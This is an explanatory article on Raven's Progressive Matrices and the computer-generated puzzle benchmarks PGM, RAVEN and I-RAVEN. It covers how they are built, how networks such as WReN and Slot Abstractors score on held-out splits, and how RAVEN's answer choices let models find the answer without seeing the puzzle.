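# Raven-style matrix puzzles and later visual puzzle benchmarks for vision-language models

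## Raven's matrices and the models now tested on them

A matrix puzzle is a grid of pictures, usually three by three, with one picture missing. The pictures, or panels, change across the grid according to rules. The solver works out the rules and chooses the missing panel from a short list of answers. The best-known matrix puzzles are in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John C. Raven introduced in 1936 and published in its standard form in 1938. Psychologists still use it in clinics and research. Computer scientists have written programs to solve it since the 1960s, and they now give similar puzzles to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

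### The test and the theory behind it

Raven devised the first version while working with the geneticist Lionel Penrose on a study of how heredity and environment contribute to intellectual disability. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trace the design to the practical conditions of that study. The researchers had to test parents and children of every age, at home, at school and at work. Some of these people could not read, many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, and the established tests took hours. Raven needed a wordless test that was more or less self-explanatory.

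The 1938 test has 60 items in five sets. It is called "progressive" because the items gradually get harder within each set and from one set to the next, as Kunda (2016) explains in *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test*. An easier version in colour and a harder one, the Advanced Progressive Matrices, followed in 1947. The three-by-three items have eight answer choices, so random guessing gets about one in eight right.

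Raven had studied with Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general factor, *g*. Raven wanted to measure one component of *g*, which Spearman called eductive ability, the ability to make sense of a confusing situation by finding the relations in it. Most psychologists now speak of fluid reasoning, a term from Raymond Cattell's later theory that means dealing with a new problem when stored knowledge does not supply the answer. Cattell contrasted it with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and habits a person has already built up.

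The case for treating the matrices as a measure of fluid reasoning is mostly statistical. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), whose *What One Intelligence Test Measures* is still the standard analysis of the test, describe maps that place ability tests close together when their scores correlate. In one such map, based on results from 241 high-school students, Raven's test sits near the middle with other complex reasoning tests, while simpler tests of vocabulary, arithmetic or spatial skill lie further out, grouped by content. Scores on the matrices therefore help predict scores on tests that look nothing like them. This evidence comes from correlations among people's scores, which matters when the test-taker is a machine.

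When psychologists give the test, they show which answer is correct on the opening items but never explain why. On this view, working out what sort of pattern counts is part of the ability being measured.

### One puzzle, step by step

Take a simple case with circles in every panel:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | one black circle | two grey circles | three white circles |
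| Middle row | one grey circle | two white circles | three black circles |
| Bottom row | one white circle | two black circles | ? |

The solver first describes the panels. The circles in them vary in two attributes, number and colour. The solver can ignore shape and size because they never change.

The solver then looks for the rules. In both the top and middle rows, the number goes one, two, three, so it rises by one at each step. Both rows also use each of the three colours once. This rule takes a little longer to find because the top row gets lighter from left to right, which looks like a second progression until the solver sees that the middle row runs grey, white, black.

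The solver uses these rules to predict the missing panel. The bottom row has one circle and then two, so the last panel needs three. The row has already used white and black, so these circles should be grey. The solver then looks for three grey circles among the eight choices. The wrong choices would probably include three black circles, to catch anyone who found the number rule but missed the colour rule. Raven designed some of his wrong answers to fit an incomplete set of rules.

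Carpenter and colleagues found that high scorers tended to construct the answer before looking at the choices, while low scorers sometimes went through the choices first, especially on hard items.

### Five kinds of rule, and why some items are hard

Almost all the items that Carpenter and colleagues examined in the Advanced test follow rules of five types.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
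|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A value stays the same within a row and changes between rows | Lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the next |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A value rises or falls by a step between neighbours | One, two, then three squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Two panels combine, or one is taken from the other, to give the third | A vertical and a horizontal line make a cross |
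| Distribution of three values | Three values of an attribute appear once each | A diamond, a triangle and a square |
| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two panels and is absent from the third | A line in the first and last panels only |

The categories overlap. In the puzzle above, the colours follow a distribution of three values, but one could equally describe them as a cycle from black to grey to white and back to black. The last rule in the table can also be described as exclusive-or, a term from logic, because an element appears in the third panel if exactly one of the first two contains it. Later computer-generated puzzles use that term.

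To find out what makes a problem hard, Carpenter and colleagues had 12 students talk aloud while solving 34 of Raven's problems, and recorded where they looked. Error rates varied with the type of rule. Students got 6% of problems wrong when the only rule was a progression, which a solver can spot by comparing two neighbouring panels. They got 17% wrong when it was addition or subtraction, and 29% wrong when it was a distribution of three values, which requires considering three panels together.

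The number of rules mattered more. Items with one rule had an average error rate of 16%, and items with three or four had 59%. Students nearly always found rules one at a time, stating them about 10 seconds apart when an item had two rules and about 24 seconds apart when it had three. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that much of the difficulty lies in managing goals in working memory, which means remembering the rules already found while keeping track of what is still unexplained. In support, they showed that among 45 students, errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle whose solution strategy the students had learned beforehand.

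A less obvious source of difficulty is deciding which shapes belong together. If one panel has a shaded square and the next has a shaded triangle and a plain square, the solver must guess whether the rule links the figures by shading or by shape. On items with such misleading cues, 74% of errors came with spoken comments showing that the student had paired the wrong elements or could not pair them at all.

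Some later evidence counts against the working-memory explanation. *The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning* (Lösche, 2016) cites studies that measured memory capacity directly and found it about as closely related to success on items with few rules as on items with many. These findings don't undermine the catalogue of rules, which researchers who build matrices by computer have drawn on ever since.

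Carpenter and colleagues also wrote two programs to test their account. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. BETTERAVEN, which could manage more goals and also had the distribution-of-two-values rule, solved 32, about as many as the best student. Both programs worked from descriptions instead of pictures. The researchers had coded these by hand from what people said they saw, such as a diamond or a dark vertical line. They argued that they could leave out perception because the students had no trouble making out the figures, and because scores on Raven's test correlate highly with scores on nonvisual tests. That is reasonable for college students, but making out the figures is a large part of the problem for a VLM.

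### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

A typical VLM has three parts: a visual encoder, a connector and a language model (*Reading Images Like Texts*, 2025). The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then updates each list using the others. The connector converts the results into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then generates its answer from a single sequence containing these converted results, called visual tokens, and the words of the question.

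The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image 896 pixels square into 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). It then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. If a three-by-three grid filled the image, each panel would get about 28 tokens, or about 15 if the image also included the eight answer choices. Small differences in size or shade could be lost in the averaging.

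This arrangement divides a panel into patches by position rather than by object, so one large circle can spread over several tokens while three small ones share a single token. (*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes another kind of encoder, whose tokens each correspond to a likely object.) FAIRAVEN started with its objects and attributes already named, but a VLM has to recover them from the tokens before it can compare panels. If it miscounts the circles, it may choose the wrong answer even if its reasoning about the rules is flawless.

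### Training on matrices and testing without training

Researchers give such puzzles to machines in two ways. The older one in modern machine learning is to train a neural network that does only matrices. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, introduced a large computer-generated collection called PGM for this purpose, and another, RAVEN, followed. In their experiments, Barrett, Hill and colleagues gave a network the eight given panels and the eight choices as images, and trained it to pick the correct choice on a great many puzzles with known answers. They then scored it on puzzles it had not seen.

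The other way is zero-shot testing, in which a general model gets the puzzle with no training on the benchmark's own items. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual IQ puzzles, uses a typical procedure in which the model receives the puzzle image and a question, writes out its reasoning, and names an option. This is much closer to what a person faces. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) criticizes earlier research on trained networks for tending to overlook that people solve matrices without first studying a large set of them.

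Models trained on a puzzle task can score far higher than models tested without that training. *JigShape* (2026) shows this for jigsaws rather than matrices. On four-by-four puzzles, models trained on the task put more than 97% of the pieces in the right place. Without such training, GPT-5.5 placed about 70% correctly, and the other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, placed between 7% and 12%, where chance is about 6%. The 97% shows that a model can learn this kind of jigsaw from examples, but it is little evidence of what a general model can do with an unfamiliar one, so the two kinds of score should not appear in the same ranking. A "zero-shot" test does not guarantee that the puzzle is unfamiliar either, since a general model may have met similar ones in its training data.

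### What a score means when the test-taker changes

Even among people, a score on Raven's test depends on preparation. Lösche tested this with 644 secondary-school pupils in Frankfurt. Half watched a video of under seven minutes that taught them rules adapted from the Carpenter catalogue, and the rest got ordinary instructions. On 26 items chosen to fit those rules, the pupils who knew the rules averaged 11.93 correct and the others 9.60. The correlation with working memory also changed, from 0.46 without the lesson to 0.62 with it. A smaller experiment that tracked eye movements suggested why: people who knew the rules were more likely to construct the answer first and then look for it. So a few minutes of coaching raised the score and also altered what the score was measuring. (This is coaching in the rules; simply taking the test twice might have a different effect.)

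Intelligence scores in developed countries rose through the twentieth century, and rose most on Raven's test, which psychologists had once thought free of cultural influence. *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) compared people born around 1940 with people born around 1990. When the two groups had the same total score, those born around 1940 had inferred more of the rules than that score suggested, so the same score did not reflect the same reasoning in both groups.

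The technical name for what fails here is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition. Let X stand for the answers, ξ for the underlying ability and g for a group of test-takers. The test is invariant for that group if, for every level of ability y,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

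where F is the probability distribution of the answers. Put plainly, once ability is fixed, knowing which group a test-taker belongs to should tell you nothing more about the answers. It is easy to see how a VLM could break this condition. An item with one simple rule and tiny, crowded shapes might be trivial for a student and very hard for a model that cannot count the shapes, while an item with four rules and large, clear shapes might be the reverse. The same total would then reflect different strengths.

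Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. The analogy seems too strong for matrices. Their worked example of a failure of invariance comes from a personality questionnaire, which has no right answers, whereas a matrix puzzle has one. A model that keeps finding the right answer on new puzzles shows a real ability to solve them. But this doesn't establish that the model has the fluid reasoning of a person with the same score, because the evidence for interpreting scores that way came entirely from correlations among people. This is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

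Yang and Kunda also object to how networks are prepared for the test. Test publishers keep the items secret from people, whereas researchers train networks on items much like those in the test. Barrett and colleagues had already noted that too much preparation can invalidate the test for people, who pick up tricks specific to it, and that the risk is worse for networks, which memorise well and readily exploit superficial cues. They therefore controlled exactly how the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. For example, a network that has seen "increasing" applied only to the number or size of shapes can be tested on whether it recognises the same rule when the shapes get darker.

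## Generating matrices from rules and withholding some of them

To test whether a network can use a familiar rule in a new setting, researchers have to know exactly which rules appeared in its training data. Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind therefore wrote the rules of each puzzle first and drew the pictures afterwards. Their collection, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), includes a short formal description of each puzzle's rules.

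### From a rule to a finished puzzle

The description is a set of triples, each made up of a rule, a kind of object and an attribute. For instance, [progression, shape, colour] means that the colour of the shapes follows a progression. Written formally, the structure of a puzzle is

S = {[r, o, a] : r ∈ R, o ∈ O, a ∈ A}, with 1 ≤ |S| ≤ 4,

so a puzzle has between one and four triples. O contains two kinds of object, shapes and lines. A contains five attributes: size, type, colour, position and number.

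R contains five rules, inspired by the catalogue of Carpenter, Just and Shell: progression, XOR (exclusive-or), OR, AND and consistent union. With OR, an element appears in the third panel if it is in at least one of the first two, and with AND if it is in both. Consistent union is a new name for the older "distribution of three values" rule.

Combining five rules, two objects and five attributes would give 50 triples, but only 29 are usable. For example, line types have no natural order, so they cannot follow a progression. Number and position also never follow rules in the same puzzle, because changing the number of shapes changes which places they fill. Most puzzles have one triple. The average is 1.37, according to *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022), a survey of networks built for matrix puzzles.

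The program builds a puzzle in four steps. Suppose that in the first step it samples a single triple, [progression, shape, colour].

In the second step, the program chooses colours that obey the rule. PGM has ten shades of grey, which can be numbered 1 to 10 in order. In a progression, the shade must strictly increase along the rows or the columns. The program might pick 1, 3, 5 for the top row, 4, 6, 8 for the middle row and 2, 4, 6 for the bottom row.

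The third step fills in everything the triple leaves open. There are seven types of shape, ten sizes, nine positions and six types of line. The program can hold these attributes constant, so that every panel contains, say, four stars of the same size. Or it can let them vary at random, as long as they don't form another rule by accident. An attribute that varies in this way is a distracting attribute, and Raven's harder items have them too. With type and number as distracting attributes, the puzzle might look like this:

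| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | four stars, grey 1 | one circle, grey 3 | six squares, grey 5 |
| Middle row | two hexagons, grey 4 | five stars, grey 6 | one triangle, grey 8 |
| Bottom row | five circles, grey 2 | three squares, grey 4 | ? |

The fourth step draws each panel as an 80-by-80-pixel image. The solver then has to find which of eight choices continues the bottom row, in this case the one with shapes in grey 6. The solver also has to discover that the type and number of shapes don't matter.

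### Eight ways to divide the data

Barrett and colleagues made eight versions of the collection, which they call regimes. Each has 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. One regime is neutral, and the other seven are held-out splits, in which every test puzzle contains something that never occurred in training.

| Regime | What training leaves out | Example |
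|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the exact puzzles in the test | Progressions on shape colour occur in both, in different pictures |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | Greys 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in training; 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the test |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the colour and size values | Greys 1 to 5 in training; 6 to 10 in the test |
| Held-out shape-colour | All rules on the colour of shapes | Colour rules apply only to lines in training |
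| Held-out line-type | All rules on the type of lines | [XOR, line, type] occurs only in the test |
| Held-out triples | Seven of the 29 triples | Training has progressions, and rules on size, but no progression on size |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 40 of the 400 workable pairs | [progression, shape, colour] and [XOR, line, type] never occur together in training |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Four of the 20 workable pairs | Rules on size and on type never occur together in training |

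(The last three examples are only illustrations of the kind of thing withheld.)

The validation puzzles always resemble the training puzzles, even when the test puzzles do not, so the drop from validation to test measures how much worse a model does on whatever is new. This drop is a better guide than the test score alone because the regimes differ in difficulty. For instance, interpolation puzzles use only half the usual colours and sizes, which makes the training set easier to learn.

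### How the Wild Relation Network scores an answer

Barrett and colleagues designed the Wild Relation Network, or WReN, to solve the puzzles. They named it after Mary Wild, who was married to John Raven and helped develop his test. WReN puts each of the eight choices in the empty space and scores the completed grid.

A small image-processing network first turns each panel into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a label for the panel's place in the grid. Call the vectors for the eight given panels x₁ to x₈, and the vector for choice k cₖ. The nine panels of the completed grid form the set Xₖ = {x₁, …, x₈, cₖ}. The score of choice k is then

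sₖ = f( Σ g(y, z) ), where the sum runs over all pairs y, z in Xₖ.

f and g are small neural networks. The network g takes two panels at a time and produces a vector describing how they relate. WReN adds these vectors, and f converts the total into a single score. After doing this for all eight choices, WReN turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and picks the choice with the highest probability.

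In the puzzle above, g might learn to detect that one panel is two shades further along than its neighbour. It would learn this through training, which adjusts f, g and the image-processing network together so that correct choices get higher probabilities. Only the comparison of panels in pairs is built into the network.

### Results on familiar kinds of puzzle

In 2018, WReN answered 62.6% of the neutral test correctly, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that received all 16 panels at once, got 42.0%. Barrett and colleagues built a version of ResNet that, like WReN, scores the choices one at a time, and it got 48.0%. Scoring choices separately therefore explains only part of WReN's lead, and the pairwise comparison probably explains much of the rest.

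A context-blind model, which saw the eight choices but not the grid, scored 22.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The choices alone therefore contain some information about the answer, though the leak seems modest and depends on the rule. On puzzles with a single triple, the model scored 30.1% when the rule was OR but only 15.7% when it was a progression.

Distracting attributes lowered WReN's score from 78.3% to 62.6%. The rules are the same with and without them, so WReN often failed to filter out irrelevant changes.

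WReN also made very different mistakes from the college students in Carpenter and colleagues' study. The students found progressions easiest, but WReN did worse on single progressions (55.4%) than on consistent unions (60.1%), and only XOR was harder (53.2%). The attribute mattered far more than the rule. WReN scored 80.1% when the rule acted on the number of shapes and 26.4% when it acted on their size. Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN had trouble detecting small differences in size. If so, some of its errors on the neutral test are perception errors.

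WReN's accuracy fell from 68.5% with one rule to 51.1% with two and 44.5% with three, but rose to 48.4% with four. A fourth rule makes a puzzle more complex, but it also gives more evidence for the right answer, because an answer that breaks any one rule is wrong.

### Results when something is new

WReN's scores in the eight regimes, in percent:

| Regime | Validation | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
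| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.5 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 45.1 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 46.6 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 52.1 |

WReN did best on values that fell between those in its training data, and it had some success combining rules it had learned separately. On held-out pairs of triples it scored 41.9%, against 15.0% for the context-blind model, so it can't have been relying on clues in the answer choices. It also hadn't simply memorised each combination of rules as a separate kind of puzzle.

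WReN had learned almost nothing that helped in the last three rows. It scored 17.2% on extrapolation, only slightly above the context-blind model's 14.1%, and exactly matched that model on held-out line-type (14.4%) and held-out shape-colour (12.5%).

### What the failures have to do with reasoning

Barrett and colleagues concluded that, "with important caveats", neural networks can learn to infer and apply abstract principles. How far to accept this conclusion depends on why the networks fail.

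WReN's 17.2% score on extrapolation may partly reflect a failure to process the images rather than a failure to learn the rule. A progression from grey 6 to grey 10 has the same abstract structure as one from grey 1 to grey 5, but WReN could have learned the rule and still failed if its image-processing part had never learned to represent the darker or lighter end of the scale. Barrett and colleagues raise this possibility.

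The shape-colour result is harder to explain this way. Training puzzles in that regime still contain shapes in many shades of grey, because colour can be a distracting attribute, so the network has seen the colours but never a puzzle in which the colour of a shape matters. It can learn to ignore shape colour without doing worse in training, and one could say it was trained to. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it with the colour of shapes. The network seems to have learned a rule about line colours rather than one it can apply to colours in general, and this is the most damaging of the 2018 results for a claim about abstract reasoning.

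People have limits of this kind too. Someone who has mastered XOR for colours might still be unsure how to apply it to the sizes of a group of shapes. Barrett and colleagues did not give a human baseline because they thought it would be misleading to compare trained models with people who had not trained for the test. Informally, they found that people with much experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often could not answer all the questions. To be readable, the sample puzzles printed with the paper use only four shades and four sizes instead of ten. Failing a PGM puzzle therefore does not show that a person or a model cannot reason.

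WReN trained on more than a million examples of a handful of rules, so even a high score on the neutral test wouldn't show that it could work out an unfamiliar kind of rule from a single puzzle.

### Training a network to name the rules

Because the puzzles are generated from known rules, researchers can also train a network to report those rules. Barrett and colleagues coded the rules of each puzzle as a string of 12 binary digits, one for each of the two kinds of object, five attributes and five kinds of rule. The triple [progression, shape, colour] is coded as 101000010000, with a 1 for shape, colour and progression. If a puzzle has several triples, its string has a 1 wherever any of their codes does.

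During training WReN had to predict this string as well as the answer. The quantity it learned to minimise was

L = L_answer + β L_rules,

where L_answer and L_rules measure its errors on the two tasks, and β sets how much the rules count. Setting β to zero gives the original training; Barrett and colleagues used 10 for the new one.

The neutral score rose from 62.6% to 76.9%. Held-out attribute pairs improved most, from 27.2% to 51.7%, and held-out pairs of triples rose from 41.9% to 56.3%. The extrapolation score fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, even though the validation score rose from 69.3% to 93.6%. Scores on held-out triples, line-type and shape-colour improved by no more than two points.

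So rule labels helped the network combine rules it had seen in training, but did very little for rules it had not seen. Other networks show the same pattern. *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2020) tested rule labels on a stronger network called SCL, and they raised its score on held-out attribute pairs from 40.8% to 79.6% but left its shape-colour score at about 12.6%. *Triple-CFN* (2024) describes a network that labels improved from 29.2% to 98.0% on attribute pairs, but only from 12.6% to 13.2% on shape-colour.

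The labels also help show where WReN goes wrong. It chose the right answer 86.8% of the time when it named the rule type correctly, and 32.1% of the time when it didn't. The gap was smaller for attributes, at 79.5% against 49.0%. This fits the idea that identifying the rule is the critical step, but it is only a correlation, since clear pictures may make both the rule and the answer easier to identify.

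If a puzzle combines a progression on shape colour with an XOR on line type, the 12-digit code lists two rules, two objects and two attributes without recording which belong together. *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning* therefore tried a 50-digit code, with one digit for each rule-object-attribute triple. On PGM, the longer code did better on held-out triples (30.8% against 23.0%) but worse on held-out attribute pairs (63.6% against 79.6%).

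### Slot Abstractors

Later networks have surpassed the 2018 scores on the neutral regime. One network in *Funny-Valen-Tine* (2024) reached 99.0% without rule labels, and another reached 99.4% with them. But gains on the neutral regime did not always carry over to the others. MLRN, an extended version of WReN, scored 98.0% on the neutral test but only 14.9% on extrapolation, below the original WReN's extrapolation score.

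*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) addresses the problem by restricting the information that reaches the network's later stages. WReN's comparison network g, by contrast, receives everything about two panels, so it can learn patterns tied to particular shades or shapes.

Mondal and colleagues' model first divides each panel into objects. It uses slot attention, a method in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete to represent different parts of the image. They trained this component to rebuild the picture from its slots, which encourages each slot to capture one object. The model then splits each slot into a vector z for the object's appearance and a vector m for its position.

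The next component compares the objects' appearance, but it passes on only information about position, weighted by the results of the comparisons. In simplified form, one comparison step is

new s = softmax( (z W_q)(z W_k)ᵀ / √D ) s W_v,

where s starts out as the position vectors m, the W's are tables of learned weights, and D is the length of the vectors. The term inside the softmax measures how strongly each pair of objects is related. The appearance vectors z affect these weights and nothing else. Later stages can therefore register that the object on the left stands in a certain relation to the one on the right, without receiving a description of either. Mondal and colleagues call this restriction a relational bottleneck.

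Without any rule labels, the Slot Abstractor got 91.5% on the neutral test and 91.6% on interpolation, so values between the familiar ones no longer appeared to reduce accuracy. On extrapolation it got 39.3%, more than double WReN's score. It also did better with less data, scoring 71.25% when trained on a fifth of the neutral puzzles, compared with 53.35% for STSN, a network with a similar first stage but no bottleneck.

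Mondal and colleagues trained the slot component on pictures from the neutral regime and then froze it. Those pictures contain every shade and size, so the slot component had already seen the values that interpolation and extrapolation withhold from the part that reasons about relations. Mondal and colleagues argue, reasonably, that people also bring visual experience to a new task instead of learning to see from scratch. But earlier networks trained only on data without those values faced a harder test, which complicates the comparison. The result also lends some support to the suspicion that WReN failed on extrapolation partly because of its vision. Vision can't have been the only cause, since 39.3% is still poor and, as Mondal and colleagues acknowledge, well below what they would expect of people.

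### Where specialist networks stand now

*Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) tests a new network, PoNG, on all eight regimes and collects the scores of several earlier networks. PoNG applies the same learned operations to each row of the grid and to each pair of rows, and was trained with rule labels. DRNet, one of the earlier networks, processes each image in two parallel streams, one for local detail and one for spatial arrangement (Zhao, Xu and Si, 2024, *Learning Visual Abstract Reasoning through Dual-Stream Networks*). The table gives test scores in percent.

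| Regime | WReN, 2018 | Slot Abstractor, 2024 | DRNet, 2024 | PoNG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 75.2 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 63.3 | 93.7 | 92.1 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 41.9 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 97.7 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 20.4 | 48.8 | 46.1 |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4 | 16.7 | 27.9 | 16.9 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
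| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 39.3 | 22.2 | 19.9 |

Recombining familiar rules is now close to solved, at least for networks built for these puzzles. Accuracy on held-out triples has risen from near chance to almost 50%, so DRNet and PoNG can sometimes apply a known rule to a known attribute even when the two were never paired in training.

Seven years of new designs and extra supervision have hardly improved scores on shape-colour, which withholds every rule on the colour of shapes. The best score in either set of published comparisons is 16.9%, from MRNet, a 2021 network, so every network compared is still close to guessing. Scores are somewhat better on line-type, which also withholds every rule on one attribute. MRNet got 30.1% and DRNet 27.9%, both more than twice what guessing gives.

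In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) similarly report that networks with near-perfect scores on familiar puzzles fall to near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes. This slightly understates how well the Slot Abstractor does on extrapolation and how well MRNet and DRNet do on line-type. But they are right to call the gap one of the field's central problems, and scoring 99% on the neutral split does not close it.

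Many papers nevertheless report only the neutral score, or leave PGM out. One reason is the amount of computation, since covering all eight regimes means training a network eight times, on 1.2 million puzzles each time. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025), for example, presents a single network meant to handle many kinds of visual puzzle, and uses only PGM's neutral regime for training and testing.

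*A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) introduced a smaller alternative, A-I-RAVEN, which adds held-out splits to RAVEN-style puzzles. Each of its ten regimes has only 70,000 puzzles. In one regime, the type of shape stays constant along every row in training but follows other rules in the test. The model PoNG scored 59.4% on that test, compared with 95.9% on similar puzzles with nothing withheld. It scored 44.7% when the same change applied to both colour and size.

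These scores are much better than the 12.6% on shape-colour in PGM, but a RAVEN puzzle has about six rules on average, so a network that misses the withheld rule can still use the others to eliminate wrong choices. In PGM, the withheld rule is usually the only one.

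## Panel layouts, answer choices and shortcuts in RAVEN

Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN (Relational and Analogical Visual rEasoNing) in 2019, a year after PGM. It contains 70,000 puzzles: 42,000 for training and 14,000 each for validation and testing. The puzzles have many rules because of the way the generator builds their pictures. PGM always places its shapes on the same three-by-three grid inside a panel, while RAVEN was designed to vary the arrangement and does. However, its answer choices were seriously flawed, because a network could learn to pick the right one without seeing the puzzle.

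### From scene to object

Yang and Kunda inspected the source code of RAVEN's generator, which describes each panel as a tree with five levels. The top level is the scene, which is the whole panel. The second is the structure, which divides the panel into parts, for example a left and a right half. Each part is a component, and each component has a layout that sets the number and positions of its objects. The objects form the bottom level, and each has a type, a size and a colour.

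A program could walk down such a tree, choosing branches at random, and produce a wide range of arrangements. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed seven by hand:

| Layout | Components | Contents of a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 1 | One object in the middle |
| 2×2Grid | 1 | Up to four objects in a grid |
| 3×3Grid | 1 | Up to nine objects in a grid |
| Left-Right | 2 | One object on each side |
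| Up-Down | 2 | One object above another |
| Out-InCenter | 2 | A large object with a small one inside it |
| Out-InGrid | 2 | A large object with a two-by-two grid inside it |

The objects are triangles, squares, pentagons, hexagons and circles, in six sizes and ten shades. Four rules can apply to their attributes: constant, progression, distribute three (called consistent union in PGM) and arithmetic. Under arithmetic, the value in the third panel is the sum or difference of the values in the first two. For position, the filled places in the third panel are the union or difference of the sets of filled places in the first two.

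All the rules apply along the rows. Each component follows four rules, one each for type, size and colour, and one for either number or position. Two more attributes, the objects' orientation and whether the objects in a component look alike, vary without a rule and act as distractors. Three of the layouts have one component and four have two, so a puzzle has either four or eight rules. The average over the seven layouts is 44/7, or 6.29, the figure Małkiński and Mańdziuk give.

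Here is a puzzle in the Center layout, with the shades numbered from light to dark:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | small square, grey 1 | small triangle, grey 2 | small circle, grey 3 |
| Middle row | medium triangle, grey 3 | medium circle, grey 1 | medium square, grey 4 |
| Bottom row | large circle, grey 2 | large square, grey 3 | ? |

The number of objects is constant, and size is constant within each row. Each row uses the same three types. The colours in the top row could follow a progression or arithmetic, since 1, 2, 3 rises by one and 1 + 2 = 3. The middle row, 3, 1, 4, fits only arithmetic, because 3 + 1 = 4. The missing panel is therefore a large triangle in grey 5.

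Zhang and colleagues also tested people on RAVEN, who got 84.4% right on average. Several networks soon scored higher.

### How the answer gives itself away

RAVEN's generator makes each of the seven wrong choices by changing one attribute of the right answer. For the puzzle above, the choices might be:

| Choice | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | large | grey 4 |
| 2 | square | large | grey 5 |
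| 3 | triangle | small | grey 5 |
| 4 | circle | large | grey 5 |
| 5 | triangle | large | grey 5 |
| 6 | triangle | medium | grey 5 |
| 7 | pentagon | large | grey 5 |
| 8 | triangle | large | grey 8 |

The advantage of making distractors this way is that only a solver who finds every rule can be sure of the answer. One who misses the colour rule can't decide between choices 1, 5 and 8, and one who misses the type rule is left with four candidates.

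But someone who has never seen the grid can also find the answer by counting. Five of the eight choices are triangles, six are large and six are the shade grey 5. Only choice 5, the right answer, has the most common shape, size and shade.

This pattern holds almost regardless of which attributes the distractors alter. Two distractors that alter the same attribute must give it different values, or they would be the same picture, so each wrong value appears only once. If k of the seven distractors alter a given attribute, the right value appears 8 − k times, which makes it the most common value unless all seven alter that attribute. More answer choices would normally make guessing harder, but here they would make the pattern clearer.

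Two teams independently reported the flaw in 2020. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues trained context-blind models, which receive only the answer choices. A ResNet scored 71.9%, and a network called CoPINet scored 94.2%, well above the human average. In *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, Benny, Pekar and Wolf got 80.2% from a context-blind ResNet. Random guessing gives 12.5%, and Barrett and colleagues' context-blind model had scored 22.4% on PGM.

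### The Attribute Bisection Tree

Hu and colleagues kept RAVEN's grids and replaced the answer choices, calling the result I-RAVEN, for Impartial RAVEN. Their method, the Attribute Bisection Tree, starts by picking three attributes of the right answer and one new value for each. In the example, suppose the new values are square, small and grey 4. The method then applies the three changes in turn. At each step it keeps every choice made so far and adds an altered copy of each:

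| Step | Choices added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | large triangle, grey 5 | 1 |
| Change type to square | large square, grey 5 | 2 |
| Change size to small | small triangle, grey 5; small square, grey 5 | 4 |
| Change colour to grey 4 | large triangle, large square, small triangle and small square, all grey 4 | 8 |

The final set of eight answer choices has four triangles and four squares, four large shapes and four small ones, and four in each shade, so counting the most common values no longer helps to find the answer. In RAVEN, the right answer differs from each of the other seven choices in a single attribute. Here, every choice differs from exactly three others in a single attribute, so this pattern doesn't single out the right answer either.

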